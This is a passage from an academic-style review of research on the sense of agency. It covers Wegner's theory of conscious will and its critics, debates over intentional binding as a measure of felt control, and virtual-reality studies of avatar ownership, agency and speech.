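4. The system behind the feeling works by interpretation. It produces a feeling of will when priority, consistency and exclusivity are all met.
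5. The feeling is therefore an estimate of what caused the action, and does not directly reveal the cause.

The experiments with the shared board and the borrowed arms are evidence for the first step. Wegner describes another example in a 2003 article also called *The Mind's Self-Portrait*. Gibson and Wegner showed people the word "deer" five times, then had them type at random for five minutes without seeing the screen. Afterwards, they rated themselves as more responsible for typing "deer" than for typing other words, although nobody had typed any of these words.

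Facilitated communication is evidence for the second step, and so is table-turning, a craze of the mid-nineteenth century. People sat with their hands on a table and waited for spirits to move it. The table often did move, and the sitters were convinced that they were not pushing it. In 1853 the physicist Michael Faraday placed force-measuring devices between the sitters' hands and the table, and found that their hands were pushing it.

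The third step is sound if "separate" just means that one system can go wrong without the other. But such systems can still be connected. A car's speedometer and engine can each fail while the other works, yet the speedometer gets its reading from the turning of the wheels. Similarly, Nahmias (2005) argues in *Agency, authorship, and illusion* that even if distinct systems form intentions and produce actions, the two may be causally connected.

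He also doubts that interpreting thoughts and actions is enough to produce the feeling. The neurologist Oliver Sacks described a woman called Christina who lost the sense of where her limbs were and learned to move by watching them. Her intentions came before her movements and matched them, and she saw no rival cause, so by Wegner's three conditions she should have felt fully in control. Yet she described herself as "disembodied". Wegner could reasonably reply that signals from the body are a further cue, but that would tie the feeling more closely to the movement itself.

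### A modest conclusion and a strong one

The numbered argument above supports the modest conclusion that the feeling of will is fallible. A much stronger conclusion is that conscious thoughts never cause actions. Suppose someone thinks of getting a soda and then gets up. If the modest conclusion is right, her feeling that the thought made her get up does not prove that it did. The stronger conclusion implies that she would have got up even without the thought.

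Wegner's critics usually attribute the strong conclusion to him, understandably, because he compares intentions to a car's turn signals, which indicate a turn without causing it. He also drew a diagram in which unconscious causes lead separately to the thought and to the action, and the only path from thought to action is labeled "apparent."

Marvan (2021) argues in *Was Wegner rejecting mental causality?* that this is a misreading caused largely by the diagram. Marvan says Wegner was explaining how the feeling arises and repeatedly denied that he was explaining how actions arise. In 2004 Wegner wrote that "of course" thought could still cause action if the feeling was not authentic.

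Marvan is right about the denials, but he has to explain away the turn signals. Wegner probably shifted between the two conclusions. The modest one is hard to dispute, but the strong one, which makes the book's title alarming, needs a different kind of evidence.

### Does the brain decide first?

Brain research might provide that evidence. Benjamin Libet and colleagues asked people to move a finger whenever they liked and to report when they became aware of deciding to move. Brain activity leading up to the movement began about 300 milliseconds before the time they reported, and the finger moved about 150 milliseconds after that time. The brain therefore seems to have started the action before the person consciously decided to move.

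Wegner cites this result but says that his theory does not depend on it. He argues that even if the feeling of will came well before the brain activity, it would still be a reconstruction of what caused the action.

Nahmias objects that the early activity may be an urge to move, which the person then decides to act on. Schurger and colleagues made the best-known later criticism in 2012. Brain activity drifts up and down all the time, and someone with no reason to move at any particular moment may move when a random upward drift crosses a threshold. When researchers align many recordings to the moment of movement and average them, the drifts look like a steady build-up. On this account, the build-up begins before the brain is committed to moving.

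Libet's participants had agreed beforehand to move a finger at some point. Nahmias distinguishes *proximal* intentions, to do something now, from *distal* intentions, to do something later. A lecturer who has planned a talk may deliver much of it without consciously intending each sentence, yet the planning shapes what she says. Libet timed only proximal intentions, so his result could not show that conscious planning has no effect on action.

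In the other study, Brasil-Neto and colleagues (1992) asked people to choose which index finger to move whenever they heard a click. A magnetic pulse to one side of the brain made them favour the finger on the opposite side, especially when they responded quickly, but they still reported willing the movements. Wegner takes this as a sign that people do not notice a hidden cause, though he concedes that the study did not measure the feeling of willing precisely enough to rule out small changes.

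That supports the modest conclusion but gives little support to the strong one, because the pulse may have worked by influencing which finger people chose. Someone who walks into a bakery because of a smell she never noticed has still decided to walk in.

Wegner's own sources include a case in which people's feelings about whether they had acted were accurate. The neurosurgeon Wilder Penfield electrically stimulated the exposed brains of conscious patients, who then made complicated movements that looked deliberate. The patients said that they had not done this and that Penfield had "pulled it out" of them. Wegner may be right that they felt this way because they had no matching thought beforehand, but what they said was still true.

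### From odd cases to ordinary ones

A hologram can make someone see an orange that is not there, but Nahmias points out that this does not show that real oranges play no part when people see oranges in a fruit bowl. Similarly, feeling will without causing anything, or acting without feeling will, does not show that intentions have no effect when the feeling and the action occur together. Each of Wegner's cases has its own explanation, such as a confederate with a hand on the mouse.

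To establish the strong conclusion, Wegner would need to show that the brain processes behind conscious intentions never influence the ones that produce actions. Nahmias calls this arrangement a "one-way exit". He considers it possible but unlikely, because the parts of the brain are so densely connected.

Schlosser (2012), in *Causally efficacious intentions and the sense of agency*, offers a rival model in which intentions do cause actions. He argues that it fits the odd cases as well as Wegner's model does, and that plenty of other evidence favours it. If he is right about the fit, the odd cases are no reason to prefer Wegner's model.

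Marvan cites one candidate for such evidence. Zschorlich and Köhling (2013) applied magnetic pulses to the brain while people intended to make a particular wrist movement, and found that the intention made the relevant motor circuits more excitable. This is hard to reconcile with the view that intentions do not affect the motor system. But it does not show that *being conscious* of the intention made the difference, since an unconscious process that produced the intention could also have prepared the circuits.

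Wegner sometimes calls the feeling misleading for a different reason, because it leaves out the vast set of mechanisms that produce every action. Nahmias replies that this makes the feeling incomplete rather than illusory. A person who sees one billiard ball knock another across the table does not see the molecules involved, but still sees what happened.

### What does the feeling represent?

Bayne (2008), in *The Phenomenology of Agency*, distinguishes two kinds of error. In a *superficial* error, the mechanism behind an experience misfires. For example, William James described a patient who closed his eyes and tried to raise his numb arm while somebody held it down. When he opened his eyes, he was surprised to find that it had not moved. In a *deep* error, the experience is wrong even when the mechanism is working normally in a normal setting. Some philosophers think colour vision is like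 this, because objects appear to have simple colour properties that nothing really has.

Wegner's cases are superficial errors, but he would need a deep one to show that conscious will in general is an illusion. Whether there is a deep error depends on what the feeling of conscious will represents. If a person reaching for a cup experiences "my thought is causing this", the experience is wrong whenever the thought is not a cause. If the experience is only "I am doing this", it could be correct even when an unconscious process moved the arm, since that process was also part of the person.

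Wegner assumes that people experience their thoughts as causing their movements. Bayne reports that several philosophers have looked for this experience in themselves and not found it. They experience the *self* as the source of their actions. Bayne has some sympathy with them, but he also imagines a world in which people's actions always match their experiences of agency by divine arrangement or coincidence, with no causal connection. The feeling of agency would surely be misleading in some way there, which suggests that it somehow involves causation.

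This disagreement will be hard to settle by introspection, since careful people report different things. But even if Wegner has described the feeling correctly, it is not what would have to cause the action. According to Marvan, the philosopher Alfred Mele made this point in 2009. When someone turns on a light, the candidate cause is the intention to flip the switch. That intention could cause the action even if the feeling of willing only accompanied it.

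### Wegner's answers

Several of Wegner's commentators objected that exceptions do not discredit the feeling of will in general. In his 2004 reply, Wegner answered that exceptions refute rules. If the earth briefly orbited a Wal-Mart in Duluth one Wednesday, he wrote, that would disprove the theory that it orbits the sun. Likewise, he argued, if the feeling of will came directly from the cause of an action, it should never be wrong. Because it is sometimes wrong, he concluded that it is never correct, though he admitted that this looked extreme.

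The errors show that people do not have infallible access to the causes of their actions. But Nahmias doubts that people experience themselves as infallible, since most have had a friend explain to them why they really did something.

Wegner's second answer was that if the feeling of will were sometimes authentic and sometimes not, the mind would need one system for each kind of action and a third to choose between them. Vision is a counterexample, because the same visual system lets people judge distances correctly and makes them misjudge the lengths of certain lines.

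Wegner's preferred design is much like this. He proposed one system that produces actions and another that estimates who produced them, and wrote that the second system's estimates are right much of the time. So by "never correct" he must have meant something like "never direct", which brings him back to the modest conclusion. He also compared the feeling of will to a ship's compass, which helps the pilot steer but does not itself steer the ship. Sailors rely on compasses even though they go wrong near large pieces of iron.

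"Illusion" is a poor word for the mistaken belief that the feeling of will is a direct view of the causes of action. Nahmias notes that a visual illusion usually persists after a person learns the truth, as when two equal lines still look unequal after someone measures them. But a person who learned that the feeling of will is an estimate could simply drop the mistaken belief.

Carruthers (2007), in *The illusion of conscious will*, also finds many of Wegner's arguments unsuccessful. He finds the argument that people constantly interpret themselves more promising, but he sees a gap in it too. The gap comes from theories that divide reasoning and decision-making between two kinds of process, commonly described as fast and automatic versus slow and deliberate.

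### How often is the feeling right?

An estimate can be poor in a laboratory and excellent everywhere else. Its overall error rate depends on how often people meet the conditions that mislead it:

overall error rate = (share of actions in misleading conditions × error rate there) + (share in ordinary conditions × error rate there)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that people misjudge who caused an action half the time in misleading conditions and one time in 1,000 in ordinary ones. A psychologist who studied only the misleading conditions would find the feeling of authorship no more accurate than chance. But if 10 of a person's 10,000 actions took place in such conditions, that person would misjudge only about 15 of the 10,000.

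| Actions in misleading conditions, out of 10,000 | Errors | Share of judgements that are right |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 15 | 99.85% |
| 1,000 | 509 | 94.9% |
| 5,000 | 2,505 | 74.95% |

Wegner's cases are compatible with a very reliable feeling of authorship, but they don't establish that the feeling is reliable, because nobody has measured the everyday error rate. Nahmias argues that it must be broadly accurate because it helps people act effectively. That is convincing for actions such as catching a ball, where a person who was often wrong about what she was doing would soon find out. It is less convincing for pressing a disconnected lift button, where the mistake has no consequences, so people could make such errors every day without noticing.

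The table also shows what would happen if misleading conditions became common. In the bottom row, a quarter of the person's judgements are wrong, although she judges each kind of condition as accurately as in the top row. She might remain just as confident, because a mistaken feeling of agency can feel the same as a correct one.

A full-time facilitator worked for hours at a time in conditions that could mislead her about who was typing. She had presumably been right about her own hands for most of her life, so she would have had good reason to trust the feeling that she was not the one typing. Software that finishes people's sentences could put many more people in misleading conditions, because it can supply words that match what a writer was just thinking. These writers could learn to distrust their sense of authorship if they regularly found out when it was wrong, but facilitators generally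 did not find out until someone tested them.

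## Does intentional binding measure the sense of agency?

Ratings of agency have been hard to interpret in nearly every experiment so far, so psychologists would like a measure that does not involve asking about agency. The one they use most is based on time. When people press a key and hear a tone a moment later, they usually judge the two events to be closer together than they were, an effect called temporal binding. Researchers who attribute it to the intention behind the press call it intentional binding, and they treat stronger binding as a sign of a stronger sense of agency.

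People have little reason to distort their estimates of the delay between an action and its effect, but researchers still have to show that these estimates are related to feeling in control.

### The clock method

Haggard, Clark and Kalogeras (2002) introduced the effect in *Voluntary action and conscious awareness*. Nine participants watched an on-screen clock whose single hand went round once every 2.56 seconds. They pressed a key whenever they liked, and a tone sounded 250 milliseconds later. They then reported where the hand had been when they pressed the key or, in separate blocks of trials, when they heard the tone. In baseline blocks, the press or the tone occurred alone.

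The baselines are necessary because people also misjudge the time of a single event. The calculation is:

shift = average error when both events occur − average error when the event occurs alone

binding = shift of the first event − shift of the tone

On average, participants placed a press 6 milliseconds late when it occurred alone and 21 milliseconds late when a tone followed, a shift of +15. They placed a tone 15 milliseconds late when it occurred alone and 31 milliseconds early when it followed their press, a shift of −46. The binding is 15 − (−46) = 61 milliseconds.

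| First event | Shift of first event (ms) | Shift of tone (ms) | Binding (ms) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary key press | +15 | −46 | 61 |
| Hand twitch caused by a magnetic pulse | −27 | +31 | −58 |
| Click of the magnet, with no twitch | −7 | −8 | 1 |

A magnetic pulse over the motor cortex caused the twitch, so participants moved without intending to. They judged the twitch and the tone to be further apart in time than expected from the baselines. This reversal is the main reason for calling the effect intentional. Haggard and colleagues speculated that the mind perceives events as further apart when its own agency could not have linked them.

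The reversal is weaker evidence than it looks. Participants could choose when to press the key, but they could not predict the twitch. They also judged a twitch that occurred alone to be 83 milliseconds later than it was. Based on the baseline errors, a twitch and a tone should have seemed 250 − 83 + 15 = 182 milliseconds apart, and a press and a tone 259. When the events occurred together, the shorter interval, between twitch and tone, seemed to grow to 240 milliseconds, while the longer one, between press and tone, seemed to shrink to 198.

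*A Bayesian psychophysics model of sense of agency* explains both changes without mentioning intention. If people think one event caused another, they judge the interval between them to be closer to the length they expect than it really is. This explanation doesn't fit perfectly, because a shift towards a single length should not have reversed which of the two intervals seemed longer. But the remaining difference is 42 milliseconds in nine people and could be noise.

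A second experiment, with 12 students, varied the delay between voluntary presses and the tone. When all the tones in a block came after 250 milliseconds, participants placed them 97 milliseconds earlier than in the baseline. When tones with that delay were mixed with later ones, the shift was only 32 milliseconds. The presses were equally voluntary in both cases, so the predictability of the tone alone can greatly change the result.

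The clock may also distort the measurement. *A spatial-attentional mechanism underlies action-related distortions of time judgment* argues that pressing a key makes people attend to the clock hand sooner, which changes the position they report. Gutzeit, Weller and colleagues (2023), in *Intentional Binding*, describe an experiment by Schwarz and Weller that fits this explanation. The clock hand briefly changed colour, which was irrelevant to the task, and participants' time judgements shifted towards the change. When the colour changed before the press or after the tone, binding reversed.

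### The interval method

Many researchers don't use the clock. They ask people to estimate the delay in milliseconds, or to hold down a key for as long as the delay seemed to last. One person may say 300 where another says 500, so an estimate means little until researchers compare it with the same person's estimate in another condition, often one in which the person only listens to two tones.

A person who listens to two tones doesn't intend to produce the second one, but they also don't move, feel a key under their finger, or know exactly when the first tone will come. Any of these differences could change how long the delay seems. *No Evidence in Favour of the Existence of 'Intentional' Binding* (Kong, Aberkane and colleagues, 2023) cites a systematic review that found that the size of the effect depends heavily on the comparison condition.

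### Binding after someone or something else acts

Buehner proposed that people perceive the interval between any two events as shorter when they believe that one caused the other, whether or not the cause is their own voluntary action. He tested this in *Understanding the Past, Predicting the Future* (2012) by having people predict when a light would flash. One group triggered the flash themselves, and a machine triggered it for another. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Causation Warps Our Perception of Time*, both groups expected the flash earlier than a baseline group did, with no reliable difference between the two.

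In 2015 Buehner repeated the original clock experiment, but used a machine to move the participant's finger instead of a magnetic pulse to make the hand twitch. Kong and colleagues report that binding was weaker than for voluntary presses but did not disappear. The reversal of binding in the original experiment may therefore have been due more to the strange twitch than to the lack of intention.

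Other evidence suggests that people's own actions increase binding but are not necessary for it. In *The developmental profile of temporal binding*, children and adults judged a delay to be shorter when an experimenter's action caused the outcome than when the two events were unrelated, and shorter still when they had acted themselves.

Suzuki, Lush and colleagues (2019), in *Intentional binding without intentional action*, used virtual reality to make a closer comparison. A blog post of the same name by one of the researchers (NeuroBanter, 2019) explains the set-up. Participants wore a headset and saw a virtual hand and a button. In the active condition, they moved their own hand to make the virtual hand press the button, and a device on their finger let them feel the press. In the fake-hand condition, they kept still but saw the hand press the button and felt the same touch. In the no-hand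 condition, the button went down by itself. A tone came after every press, and participants estimated the delay.

Binding was equally strong for active and fake presses, and weaker when the button moved by itself. In a follow-up experiment, however, people reported a stronger sense of agency for active presses than for fake ones. If both results are right, the sense of agency can change while binding stays the same. Suzuki and colleagues concluded that linking binding to agency requires showing an effect beyond what ordinary causal binding would produce.

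### A failed replication

Wiesing and Zimmermann (2024), in *Intentional binding*, suspected that Suzuki's method had hidden a real difference. When short and long delays come in random order, people's estimates drift towards the middle of the range, which could mask small effects. Wiesing and Zimmermann therefore ran one version with each delay in its own block and another with the delays mixed. In both, the fake hand made movements the researchers had recorded beforehand. They then ran a direct replication, in which participants watched recordings of their own movements, as Suzuki's participants had. Each experiment had 26 people and used delays of 200, 400 and 800 milliseconds (an average of 467).

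| Experiment | Active press (ms) | No hand (ms) | Fake hand (ms) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delays in blocks | 271 | 308 | 335 |
| Delays mixed | 315 | 346 | 351 |
| Direct replication | 378 | 411 | 410 |

Estimates were shorter for active presses than for fake ones in all three experiments. The difference was 64 milliseconds with blocked delays and 32 milliseconds in the direct replication, where Suzuki's result predicted no difference. But the experiments did not support the suspicion that prompted them, since estimates drifted towards the middle about as much with blocked delays as with mixed ones. Wiesing and Zimmermann then suggested that Suzuki's equipment had tracked hands less precisely, but they did not test this explanation.

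The replication makes it hard to rely on Suzuki's finding of equal binding. The results with the fake hand are also a problem for the causal explanation. If that explanation were right, seeing a hand press the button should have produced at least as much binding as seeing the button move by itself, but it produced less when delays were blocked and never produced more.

Wiesing and Zimmermann go too far in concluding that binding is tied to intention rather than to causality. Participants in the active condition intended to press the button, but they also moved an arm and felt it move, so the experiments cannot separate the effect of the intention from that of the movement.

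### Keeping the movement the same

Kong and colleagues tried to separate them. In one condition, participants pressed a key when they chose. In another, an experimenter wearing a glove pushed the participant's finger down onto the key. In a third, participants didn't move, and an outside event such as a tone replaced the press. In every condition, a cross on the screen disappeared shortly before the first event so that people could tell it was coming. The second event was a tone in one experiment and a light in the other, with 43 people in each.

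| Second event | Own press (ms) | Finger pushed down (ms) | No movement (ms) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tone | 287 | 303 | 336 |
| Light | 245 | 238 | 274 |

Estimates were shorter with both kinds of movement than with no movement, but intending the movement made little difference. Kong and colleagues tested this with Bayes factors, which indicate how many times more likely the data are if an effect exists than if it doesn't. They treated a value above 3 as substantial evidence for an effect and a value below a third as substantial evidence against one. The Bayes factor for intention was 0.82 with the tone, which is inconclusive, and 0.15 with the light, which is substantial evidence against an effect.

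These values depend on how large an effect the researchers expected. Kong and colleagues used the largest effect in an earlier study, about 120 milliseconds. Their own check showed that the result with the light is no longer substantial evidence against an effect if the expected size is below roughly 57 milliseconds. An effect of 10 or 20 milliseconds could therefore still exist. *On the Role of Interoception in Body and Object Perception*, which rejects binding as an indicator of agency, also notes that any effect of intention has been rather small.

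Gutzeit and colleagues had people press a key in both conditions and changed only whether the press seemed to have an effect. Their first experiment, with 40 people, instead used the usual comparison. Participants either pressed a key that made a symbol turn yellow or just watched a symbol appear and turn yellow, then reproduced the delay by holding down the space bar. Their reproductions were too short by 149 milliseconds after pressing and 79 milliseconds after watching. The larger underestimate after pressing is the normal binding effect.

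In the second experiment, another 40 people pressed a key every time. In the agency condition, a white symbol turned yellow after the press. In the comparison condition, the symbols had already been changing colour at random, and they changed once more after the press. On average, people rated how responsible they felt for the change at 79% in the agency condition and 26% in the comparison condition. But they underestimated the delay by 131 milliseconds in the agency condition and 143 in the comparison condition, so the binding was no stronger when people felt more responsible.

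This is the clearest evidence against using binding to measure felt agency, because the ratings changed enormously and binding did not. It also fits poorly with the causal explanation, since people who felt so little responsibility presumably did not think they had caused the change. However, *Evaluating the Bayesian causal inference model of intentional binding through computational modeling* cites an earlier experiment in which binding disappeared when people believed the two events had no causal connection. Gutzeit and colleagues suggest that people may group any two events that seem to belong to the same episode, whether or not they think one caused the other.

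The press in the comparison condition did trigger the final colour change, so the low ratings were partly mistaken, because participants were disowning an effect they had caused. A defender of binding could argue that participants had a feeling of agency, which binding detected, but that their explicit judgement went wrong because the symbols had been changing anyway. That is possible, but it assumes that binding measures the feeling of agency, which is the point in dispute.

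Binding also does not seem to measure the prediction central to the comparator model. Desantis, Hughes and Waszak (2012), in *Intentional Binding Is Driven by the Mere Presence of an Action*, found that binding was no stronger when people could predict which effect their action would have.

### Do people who show more binding feel more control?

If binding measured felt control, people with more binding should generally report more control. Vogel, Jording and colleagues (2024), in *Temporal binding and sense of agency in major depression*, tested 81 people, about half of them patients with depression, and found no significant correlation between binding and scores on an agency questionnaire. This is fairly weak evidence, since the questionnaire asks about people's sense of agency in general, not about the key presses in the experiment. A better test compares binding with ratings from the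 same task. *My avatar moves with me, so I am the one acting*, a 2026 virtual-reality study, did this for active and passive movements at three delays. More binding went with higher ratings in only one of the six comparisons, the one for active movements at the shortest delay.

*Working Memory as a Candidate Mechanism* points out that weak correlations don't make either measure invalid, because binding and ratings may reflect different levels of agency. Noise also limits how strongly two measures can correlate:

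highest expected correlation = √(reliability of the first × reliability of the second)

Suppose, for illustration, that binding had a reliability of 0.5 and ratings had a reliability of 0.7. The correlation between them would be only about .59 even if they measured exactly the same thing, so a correlation of .3 might not be strong evidence that they measure different things. Correlations close to zero are harder to explain by noise, and if noise is the explanation, binding is still a poor guide to any one person's experience.

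Individual results are erratic. The conference abstract *Intentional binding: unintentional artifact?* examined each person's results separately instead of averaging them. In 15 of 35 people in one dataset and 11 of 20 in another, the action, the outcome or both shifted in the wrong direction. These counts are less bad than they sound, because each person had two chances to show a reversal. If each shift went the wrong way in a quarter of people, independently of the other, 44% would have at least one reversal. Still, a researcher could not sensibly conclude from a reversal that a person had a weak sense of agency.

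The methods also give conflicting results. As the delay gets longer, binding usually weakens in the clock method but grows in the interval method. Siebertz and Jansen, cited by Wiesing and Zimmermann, found no correlation between people's results on the two methods. It is therefore unlikely that both are good measures of the sense of agency.

Even two versions of the interval method can give different results. *Method matters* (Silver, Tatler and colleagues, 2026) reports an online experiment in which some people typed an estimate of the delay and others reproduced it with two key presses. Within each group, some people caused the outcome and others only watched. The experiment used seven delays, ranging from 0.2 to 2.6 seconds. At five of them, the difference between causing and watching depended on how people answered. Where causing and watching clearly differed, those who only watched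 gave shorter judgements, which is the opposite of binding.

Silver and colleagues admit that their watching condition was flawed. The on-screen button went down instantly, whereas people who pressed a key may have felt that the interval began when they decided to press or started to move. They also excluded 74 of the 210 participants, mostly for implausible answers. The experiment is therefore weak evidence about whether binding exists, but it shows that a researcher's choice of method and delay can determine the result.

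### How to read a study that uses binding

Binding can show that people judged one delay to be shorter than another. It also occurs when a machine causes the outcome, so it does not show that people controlled the outcome. Binding after a machine's action does not show that people falsely claim the action as their own either, because they may know that the machine did it. Intention may add a little to the effect, but movement and predictability can also change it.

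When a study reports that something strengthened or weakened the "implicit sense of agency", it is safest to read this as "made the delay seem shorter or longer" unless the study meets two requirements. First, the movement, the sensations and the predictability of events should be the same in the conditions it compares. Second, people's ratings of control should have changed in the same direction as the binding. Haggard and colleagues' comparison of presses with twitches fails the first requirement. Gutzeit and colleagues' second experiment nearly meets the first but fails the second. In Pryke and colleagues' brain-stimulation experiment, wins and losses came with different sounds, which may have affected how long the delay seemed.

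The first condition is especially hard to meet in studies of avatars or of machines that help people move, because changing who is in control usually also changes what people see and feel. Even a study that meets both conditions covers only a single action and a delay of a few seconds at most, so it cannot show whether someone felt in control while spending an hour writing a letter.

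## When do a virtual body's movements feel like one's own?

Someone wearing a virtual-reality headset can look down and see an avatar, a computer-generated body, in place of their own. The avatar can copy the person's movements, alter them, or move while the person sits still. Researchers can therefore change how the avatar moves and ask people whether they still feel they are making the movements they see.

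### Owning a hand and controlling it

An avatar that copies someone's movements usually makes them feel both that the body is theirs and that they control it. Kalckert and Ehrsson (2012) separated these two feelings with a much simpler device in *Moving a rubber hand that feels like your own*. Participants put their right hand in a box with a life-sized wooden hand on top. A rod joined the two index fingers, so the wooden finger moved whenever the participant tapped.

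Sometimes the participant did the tapping, and sometimes they relaxed while the experimenter secretly moved both fingers. The wooden hand either lay in a natural position or pointed the wrong way. After three minutes in each condition, the 32 participants rated statements about ownership and agency from −3 (totally disagree) to +3 (totally agree).

| Who moved the fingers | Position of the wooden hand | Ownership | Agency |
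|---|---|---|---|
| Participant | Natural | 2.12 | 2.52 |
| Participant | Turned round | −0.62 | 2.20 |
| Experimenter | Natural | 1.57 | −0.61 |
| Experimenter | Turned round | −0.91 | −1.50 |

When the hand was turned round, people no longer felt that it was theirs but still felt that they controlled it. When the experimenter moved the fingers, people still felt that the hand was theirs but not that they were moving it. *Neural Substrates of Body Ownership and Agency during Voluntary Movement* reports the same pattern in a later experiment.

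Participants who tapped did move the wooden finger, so only their feeling of owning the hand was an illusion. The experiment shows that people can mistake a hand for their own while correctly sensing that they control it. It provides less evidence about when people wrongly feel in control.

But the two experiences were not completely independent. Agency ratings were higher when the hand was in a natural position, even when the experimenter moved it. *That's my hand therefore that's my willed action* reports a stronger effect. Once participants felt that a fake hand was theirs, the hand pressed a button that gave them an electrical stimulus. They attributed the press to their own will, and the stimulus felt weaker, as it does when people deliver it themselves. Kalckert and Ehrsson's participants could feel something pulling their finger, which may be why they did not make the same mistake.

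Delays also affect ownership and agency differently. In another of Kalckert and Ehrsson's experiments, with 20 people, the wooden finger moved about half a second after the participant's. Average ownership fell from 1.63 to −0.99, and agency from 2.44 to 0.66. Kalckert and Ehrsson count only averages of 1 or more as agreement, so they report that the delay eliminated both, but an agency rating of 0.66 is still slightly positive. *Revisiting the link between body and agency* (Zopf, Polito and Moore, 2018) cites a similar experiment with a robot hand, in which a delay of 290 milliseconds abolished ownership but only weakened agency, which disappeared at 590 milliseconds.

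### When the avatar improves a movement

An avatar can also follow a person's movement but change its size or direction. In *Self-attribution of distorted reaching movements in immersive virtual reality* (Debarba, Boulic and colleagues, 2018), people reached for targets that always looked equally far away, but the distance they had to move their real hand varied. To take an invented example, a target that looked 30 centimetres away might need a reach of 25 or 35 centimetres.

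Some participants judged whether the movement they saw matched the one they had made. They were poor at detecting a mismatch when they did not know what kind of distortion to look for, which fits Fourneret and Jeannerod's results with the veering line.

In a related experiment, Debarba, Khoury and colleagues made a target easier or harder to hit without changing how it looked (*Perception of Redirected Pointing Precision in Immersive Virtual Reality*). The display nudged the virtual finger so that the target behaved as if it were larger or smaller.

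In *Avatar error in your favor*, the avatar sometimes moved a different finger from the one the user had moved. Users tolerated these swaps more when the swap helped them reach the target than when it got in their way. According to the paper, earlier experiments had found the same for reaches with the whole arm. Under the simple comparator model, whether a distortion helps or hinders should not matter, since a 5-centimetre error is the same size either way.

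It explains this with a theory of error detection by Logan and colleagues. One process checks the details of a movement, such as which finger moved, while another checks whether the person achieved what they intended. If the second process detects no error, the person may feel that they made the movement, even if the first detects one.

A more mundane explanation is that people have little reason to think about their fingers unless they miss the target and wonder what went wrong. They might notice helpful swaps just as well as harmful ones if they were looking for them. Either way, people are less likely to notice that a system is changing their movements when the changes make them more successful.

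These people's mistake is also easy to overstate. A user who reaches for a target with the avatar's help did reach for it, and would have ended up elsewhere if they had reached elsewhere. If they would have missed without help, they are wrong to credit themselves with the movement's accuracy, but not with the movement itself.

People may also change their movements to match the avatar's. *Effect of unilaterally manipulating the step length of an embodied avatar* describes an experiment by Burin and colleagues in which people tried to draw straight lines while their avatar drew ellipses. Their lines became more elliptical without their realising it, especially when they felt that the avatar's body was theirs. Fourneret and Jeannerod's participants steered against the distortion instead, but they could straighten the line they saw that way. If people drift towards the avatar's movement, the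 mismatch shrinks and the movement becomes easier to accept.

### Walking while sitting down

Some avatars move when the user has done nothing. In *First Person Perspective of Seated Participants Over a Walking Virtual Body*, Kokkinara, Kilteni and colleagues (2016) had 28 people sit on a stool and move only their heads while an avatar walked through a mountain landscape for four minutes. Each person did this twice, once seeing the avatar's body in place of their own and once seeing it from about a metre to one side. Balls occasionally appeared along the path as a signal to look at the avatar's legs.

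Afterwards, participants rated from 1 to 7 how much they agreed that the leg movements "were caused by my movements". Ratings were much higher when they had seen the body from a first-person view. In the researchers' statistical model, this view made the odds of a rating above any given point on the scale about 80 times higher. That figure measures the difference between the two views rather than how strongly people agreed, so someone whose rating rose from 1 to 3 would have contributed to it while still disagreeing.

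Later studies in which the avatar moves while the user stays still describe a fairly weak illusion of agency. *Neuroendocrine Response and State Anxiety Due to Psychosocial Stress Decrease* calls it "feebler" than the illusion of ownership. *Repeated Exposure to Illusory Sense of Body Ownership and Agency*, a study of elderly people, says that agency over the avatar's walking was preserved "to some extent".

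Since nobody's legs moved, the comparator model has trouble explaining why anyone agreed. Kokkinara and colleagues suggest that seeing the legs walk may have led people to form an intention to walk. They also point out that whenever people have looked down before and seen their legs walking, they have been walking. In the Bayesian version of cue integration, this experience would give people a high prior probability that the walking is theirs. The researchers predict that people would not claim a less automatic action unless something had made them think of it beforehand, as the instructions did in the helping-hands experiments.

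For half the participants, the view also swayed from side to side and up and down, as it does when a person walks. The sway made the scene more realistic but reduced the sense of agency, perhaps because it moved the view when participants had not moved their heads, the one part of the body they controlled. However, the comparison was between two small groups (p = .028).

The researchers also looked for physical signs of the illusion when the avatar climbed a hill. Skin conductance rose by 0.59 microsiemens in the first-person view and 0.29 in the outside view. Heart rate rose by about 1.5 beats a minute in the first-person view and hardly changed in the other, but this difference was not quite statistically significant, and breathing showed no effect. Kokkinara and colleagues suggest that people's bodies may have been preparing for the effort of the climb. However, participants did not report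 more effort in the first-person view, and the climb may simply have been more exciting when they seemed to be inside the avatar.

### Speaking with someone else's voice

In 2014 Domna Banakou and Mel Slater tested whether people would also attribute an avatar's speech to themselves. According to ISPR's *Illusion makes people speak with voice of their avatar* (2014), 44 people put on motion-capture suits and headsets. For some, the avatar copied their movements, and for others it moved independently. The avatar then unexpectedly spoke some words in a voice higher than the participant's own.

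People whose avatar had copied their movements felt more strongly that they had been speaking. When they later read words aloud, their voices rose by an average of 15 hertz, towards the pitch of the avatar's voice. The other group's voices hardly changed. Some participants had also felt vibrations on their throat in time with the syllables, which strengthened the effects.

The change in pitch looked like evidence that the illusion affected more than people's ratings. Banakou and Slater suggested that people took the avatar's first few words to be their own and that their brains then prepared to speak in the same way. If so, the comparator model would be relevant again, because the later words could be compared with a motor plan.

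Banakou and Slater (2017) tested this by removing participants' control over the avatar's limbs, in *Embodiment in a virtual body that speaks produces agency over the speaking*. Another 36 people sat still, moving only their heads, and watched a virtual ball tap the avatar's hands and abdomen. Vibrators on their own bodies buzzed either in time with the ball or at random. Then the avatar spoke nine Spanish words, 14 times each.

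Both groups felt strongly that the body was theirs and that they were speaking, but neither group's vocal pitch moved towards the avatar's. So people can feel that they are speaking without this change, and Banakou and Slater gave up the idea that a new motor plan causes the feeling. They now think that people reason, in effect, "This is my body, it is talking, therefore I must be talking".

The change in pitch seems to occur only when people have actually controlled the avatar's body, so it cannot serve as an indirect test of whether they felt they were speaking.

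Both groups in the second study gave high ratings, which makes the ratings harder to trust than those in the first. Without a condition in which the illusion failed, there is no way to tell how much of the agreement came from suggestion. In the study's favour, the experimenters did not mention the voice until the questions at the end.

Participants also agreed more strongly that they had been speaking the words than that the voice was their own. They may have felt that they were speaking in a stranger's voice. Or, after repeatedly hearing a word while watching a mouth form it, they may have been saying it silently themselves, in which case the feeling was partly accurate.

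### Two people in one avatar

When two people control a shared avatar, the movements that one person did not make come from the other, not from a computer as in the cases so far. The avatar may, for example, average the two people's movements. Hapuarachchi and Kitazaki (2022), in *Knowing the intention behind limb movements of a partner increases embodiment*, describe an experiment of this kind by Fribourg and colleagues. Participants were good at estimating how much control they had, but they overestimated their agency when they could anticipate how the avatar would move. In another experiment, by Hagiwara and colleagues, a shared avatar moved more smoothly and in straighter lines than the people controlling it.

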